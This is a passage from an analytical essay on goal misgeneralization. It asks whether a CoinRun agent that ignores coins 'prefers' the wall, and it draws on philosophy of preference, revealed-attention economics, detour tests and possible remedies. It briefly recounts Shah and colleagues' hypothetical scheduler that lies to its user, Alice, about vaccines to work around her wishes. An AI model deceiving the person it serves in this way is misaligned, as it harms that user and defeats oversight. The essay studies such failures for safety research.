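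"The wall" stands for whatever the agent heads for, which was further right in Langosco and colleagues' network. The second premise is true by definition, so the argument can't show that any real agent is coin-blind. The first premise relies on the usual meaning of "prefer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, unlike "good" or "is desired", which evaluate a single item.

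### What follows and what doesn't

If the argument is sound, the agent never compared the coin with the wall, so it has no ranking of the two. This differs from indifference in preference logic, which means ranking two things as equal. Someone who has never heard of quinces likewise has no ranking of quinces and pears.

The agent may still have a goal. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act to bring it about. An agent that jumps gaps and dodges saws to get to the right-hand end meets this condition, whether or not it perceives coins. The theory is broad, since it also implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. A stricter version requires the agent to do whatever it believes will bring the outcome about, and it is much less clear that a CoinRun network has beliefs.

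An agent that doesn't perceive the intended target can still be unsafe. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. It can do this without noticing what it damages. A warehouse robot that can't detect people is at least as dangerous as one that detects them but disregards them.

Some kinds of failure are impossible for an agent that does not perceive the target. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user called Alice. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls, but still tries to get her to a restaurant by lying to her about vaccines. It could not work around her preference without representing it. An agent that does not perceive the coin is therefore a poor model of the scheduler, although both pursue a goal learned in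 training.

### What registering an object requires

The first premise doesn't require the agent to see both things at the moment of choice. People can prefer the sea to the mountains while sitting in an office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent desires, which are affecting the mind now, from standing desires, such as a wish for new skates that stays in the background for months. But a person with a standing preference can still think of both things through memory or description. A memoryless CoinRun agent has only the current image, so a coin it doesn't detect there can't affect its choice.

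"Register" can mean several things, as "see" did in the four claims about the sprinkler. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort scientists' and philosophers' uses of "representation" into three levels. At the first, an internal state carries information about something. At the second, the information is relevant to the system's goals or in a format other parts of the system could use. At the third, the system uses the information. Baker and colleagues don't consider any level the correct one, because each suits different research.

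The first level is too weak for the argument about the coin. A coin changes the pixels and therefore the first layer's activations, so almost any network with a coin in its image would count as registering it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, the result is "an utterly vacuous outlook".

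The second level fits the idea of a perceptual failure better. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to read. Similarly, a coin-blind network might have information about the coin in its early activations without turning it into a usable signal.

The third level creates a complication. If registering the coin requires using it, an agent with an excellent coin detector that affects nothing would count as blind. It is clearer to separate three cases:

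| Case | Does the network detect the coin? | Does the coin signal affect the choice? | Does the agent prefer the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No |
| Disconnected | Yes | No | No, because the coin plays no part in the choice |
| Outweighed | Yes | Yes, but too weakly | Yes, in a minimal sense |

The argument therefore applies both to blind agents and to agents with a detector that never influences their choice, since such a detector gives no more reason to speak of a preference than having no detector. The n = 5 mouse is the best example of the third case, because the cheese signal affects its choice at the fork but is often outweighed by whatever draws it to the corner.

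A signal can also be used in one part of a network and not in another. According to Baker and colleagues, some researchers count an internal state as used if it influences another subsystem, even when it has no visible effect on behaviour. A coin that raised the critic's estimate but left the actor's probabilities unchanged would meet that standard. The network would then, in a sense, represent the coin as valuable, but the agent would still choose its moves without comparing the coin with the wall.

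### Pursuing the wall without comparing it with anything

One reply is that an agent can pursue the wall without comparing it with anything. This is true, and it supports the conclusion, because such an agent may pursue the wall but does not prefer it to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires an agent to pursue a goal, but not to perceive the one it ignores. Their introduction illustrates the failure with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. To test the definition, they generated paths for several kinds of policy on a 20 × 20 grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. They imitated goal misgeneralization by moving the intended goal to a random square and generating the shortest path to its old square, with a rule that didn't use the new location.

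Their calculation nonetheless gave a probability of 0.9999 that such a path came from a goal-directed agent, the same as for a policy that always went to the real goal. For a policy that moved at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674. The definition therefore separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that doesn't see the real goal from one that sees it and ignores it.

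Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter. It requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions; otherwise, they would call the failure one of capability. They provisionally count a model as capable if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. One of their examples is an assistant that scores flights by cost, number of stops and whether they involve flying at night. Changing the weights on these features could make it choose the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that.

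By analogy, an agent without a coin feature isn't capable of fetching moved coins, so its failure wouldn't be goal misgeneralization. But the analogy is imperfect because a neural network can develop new features while researchers tune it, and a coin-blind agent already knows how to jump and dodge. If it learned to fetch coins much faster than an untrained network, it would count as capable. The ACE agent's quick improvement suggests this could happen. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the classification therefore depends on how quickly the agent could learn to detect coins, not directly on whether it detects them now.

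### Can preferences be read from choices alone?

Another reply rejects the first premise by appealing to revealed-preference theory, which economists use to infer preferences from choices. In the simplest version, an agent ranks one option at least as high as another if it chooses the first from some set that contains both. By this standard, the agent revealed a preference for the wall when it went there with the coin available, whatever was happening inside the network.

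This definition has odd consequences. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned nearly the same reward. An invisible coin is still available, so by this definition the agent would prefer the wall to an object that its input doesn't contain. Coins it hit by accident would also count as choices.

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out that the standard inference assumes the person considered every option. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results may pick the best item there and miss one on the second page that she would have liked more. *Revealed Attention* adds that if there are no limits on what a person might overlook, any preference can explain any set of choices. By that reasoning, an agent that runs past every coin could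 still prefer coins if we assume nothing about what it overlooks.

Masatlioglu and colleagues recover some information by assuming that removing an overlooked option doesn't change which other options the person considers. If $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of options she considers when $S$ is available, then

$$\Gamma(S)=\Gamma(S\setminus\{y\})\quad\text{whenever } y\notin\Gamma(S).$$

Suppose a shopper looks only at the two most advertised phones, $x$ and $y$, and buys $x$. When the shop stops selling $y$, a third phone, $z$, moves into the top two, and she buys $z$ instead. Removing $y$ changed her choice, so she must have considered it. She bought $x$ while considering $y$, so she preferred $x$ to $y$.

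Deleting the coin or the cheese tests an agent in the same way. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, it may have missed the object, or perceived and rejected it. Choices alone often can't show which explanation is right. In *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025), Carpentiere and Petralia show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of choice with limited attention, so the same choices can have different explanations.

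A behaviourist can accept the odd consequences and say that "prefers" only summarises a pattern of choices. The disagreement is then mostly about the word. But most people would want to know whether the agent would still choose the wall if it could detect the coin, and a preference in this sense gives no reason to expect that it would.

Functionalists take a middle position. They identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour, and on one version, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are real if the best explanations of behaviour need them. This allows machines to have preferences. Yet "it runs right" predicts a coin-blind agent's moves just as well as "it prefers running right to getting coins", so the preference explains nothing extra. To predict which way the n = 5 mouse turns, by contrast, it helps a lot to know how strongly the cheese and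 the corner each attract it. (Mentalists, who think of preferences as states of mind, typically deny that machines have any. For them the conclusion holds for every CoinRun agent, sighted or not.)

### When training shapes both seeing and wanting

The hardest reply to answer is that the agent may fail to see the coin because of what training rewarded. The same reward shaped every layer of the network, so its vision and its preferences were trained together. If the agent never needed the coin, its lack of a coin detector and its lack of interest in coins have the same cause. Perhaps there is no fact about which of the two explains why it ignores the coin.

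Behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from what it thinks. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

But two things can have the same cause and still be different. A person with no interest in mushrooms may never learn to tell them from dead leaves. Her indifference explains why she doesn't notice a mushroom as she walks past it, but she still isn't choosing the path over the mushroom. If she later becomes interested in mushrooms, she will still have to learn to recognise them.

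Networks trained end to end can also have parts that researchers are able to change separately. Hilton and colleagues removed a saw feature and left their agent's other skills intact, and Mini and colleagues moved the mouse's apparent target by changing one activation. Both edits changed what the later layers received but not the layers themselves. Seeing and wanting can therefore be separated in some networks, but researchers need to test this in each one.

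In other cases, the objection still has some force. Suppose a feature responds only to coins beside walls. It could be a coin detector that fails in the open, or a working detector for the end of a level. One family of philosophical theories tries to settle such questions by asking what a state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters usually take a state's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. On this view, a state misrepresents when it gives the response meant for one thing but something else is present.

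If training counts as a similar process, it selected the feature on levels where the coin and the wall always appeared together. Those levels can't determine whether the feature's function is to detect coins or the ends of levels, just as they can't determine which of the two the agent should pursue. The false coin in Hilton and colleagues' network was a mistake if the function is to detect coins, but perhaps not if it is to detect the ends of levels. The dispute over whether channel 55 is a belief or a motive arises for a similar reason.

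Theories of desire suggest that the dependence runs mainly one way. On a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A network with no representation of the coin couldn't desire it in this sense, but a network could represent the coin without desiring it. (The theory fits the critic better than the actor, because the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. A critic that values the wall would give the network a desire for the wall, even if the actor learned only to run right.)

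### The detour test

If an agent goes out of its way for an object, it must register something about that object. An agent that couldn't perceive the object would make the same detour just as often if the object were removed. Researchers should therefore run each level twice, with and without the object. Suppose an agent climbs to a side ledge in 30 of 100 levels when a coin is there. If it still climbs there in 29 levels without the coin, the ledge itself is probably attracting it. If it climbs there in only 5, it must be responding to the coin.

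The agent in Langosco and colleagues' third game is a better candidate than the CoinRun agent for preferring a proxy to its target. It moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It evidently registers keys, and since it also opens chests, it probably registers those too.

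A detour doesn't show exactly what the agent detects. Keys the agent has collected appear in the top-right corner of the image, and it occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them again. Its detector seems to respond to anything that looks like a key, including keys it already has.

Changing an object's appearance can help narrow down which features an agent uses to recognise it. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly hunt cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms as they would real ones. This suggests that frogs recognise prey using only the features that the cutouts and worms share, though Baker and colleagues caution that unnatural stimuli might engage different mechanisms. An equivalent test in CoinRun would offer the agent grey coins and yellow squares to see which it makes detours for.

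An agent that never makes a detour for a coin may not see the coin, may see it without this affecting its actions, or may be drawn to it but more strongly drawn to running right. Tests in which the agent gives up less by making the detour can help to identify the third case, because an agent with even a weak attraction to coins should make a detour when it gives up almost nothing. In CoinRun, however, collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent that takes it loses any chance of running further right. Researchers could switch off that rule during the test, so that a detour takes only a few extra steps. If the agent still ignored coins, they would have to look inside the network to find out whether it saw them.

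### Different remedies

Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a product may sell badly because consumers have a low opinion of it or because they don't notice it, and that companies need a different strategy for each problem. Similarly, a blind agent needs a detector for the target, while an indifferent agent needs its existing detector connected to its actions, or given more weight if the connection is too weak.

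Connecting a detector should usually be easier than building one. Baker and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for a new task requires only that the model already contain the right information in a usable format, even if it never used that information before. A coin detector that the agent doesn't yet use would therefore be enough. But if the detector responds only to coins beside walls, giving it more weight might make the agent pursue those coins more without changing how it responds to coins in the open.

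Training on levels with moved coins can address the failure whether the agent doesn't see the coin or sees it and ignores it. Even an agent that doesn't see the coin would get some reward to learn from, because it runs into many coins by accident. Researchers who can move the target during training therefore don't have to diagnose the failure first. But they have to know what to move, and Shah and colleagues consider anticipating every relevant kind of variation before deployment a core difficulty.

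Whether the agent perceives the coin matters more for remedies that don't rely on anticipating the change. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that all fit the training data and asking a human whenever the models disagree. This requires at least one model to detect the coin and act on it. If no model detects the coin, they may all run past it, and the human won't be consulted. Shah and colleagues also suggest inspecting a model's internal computation. They expect this to help most when the model encodes the knowledge that its actions aren't what people intended, but an agent that can't detect the coin has no such knowledge.
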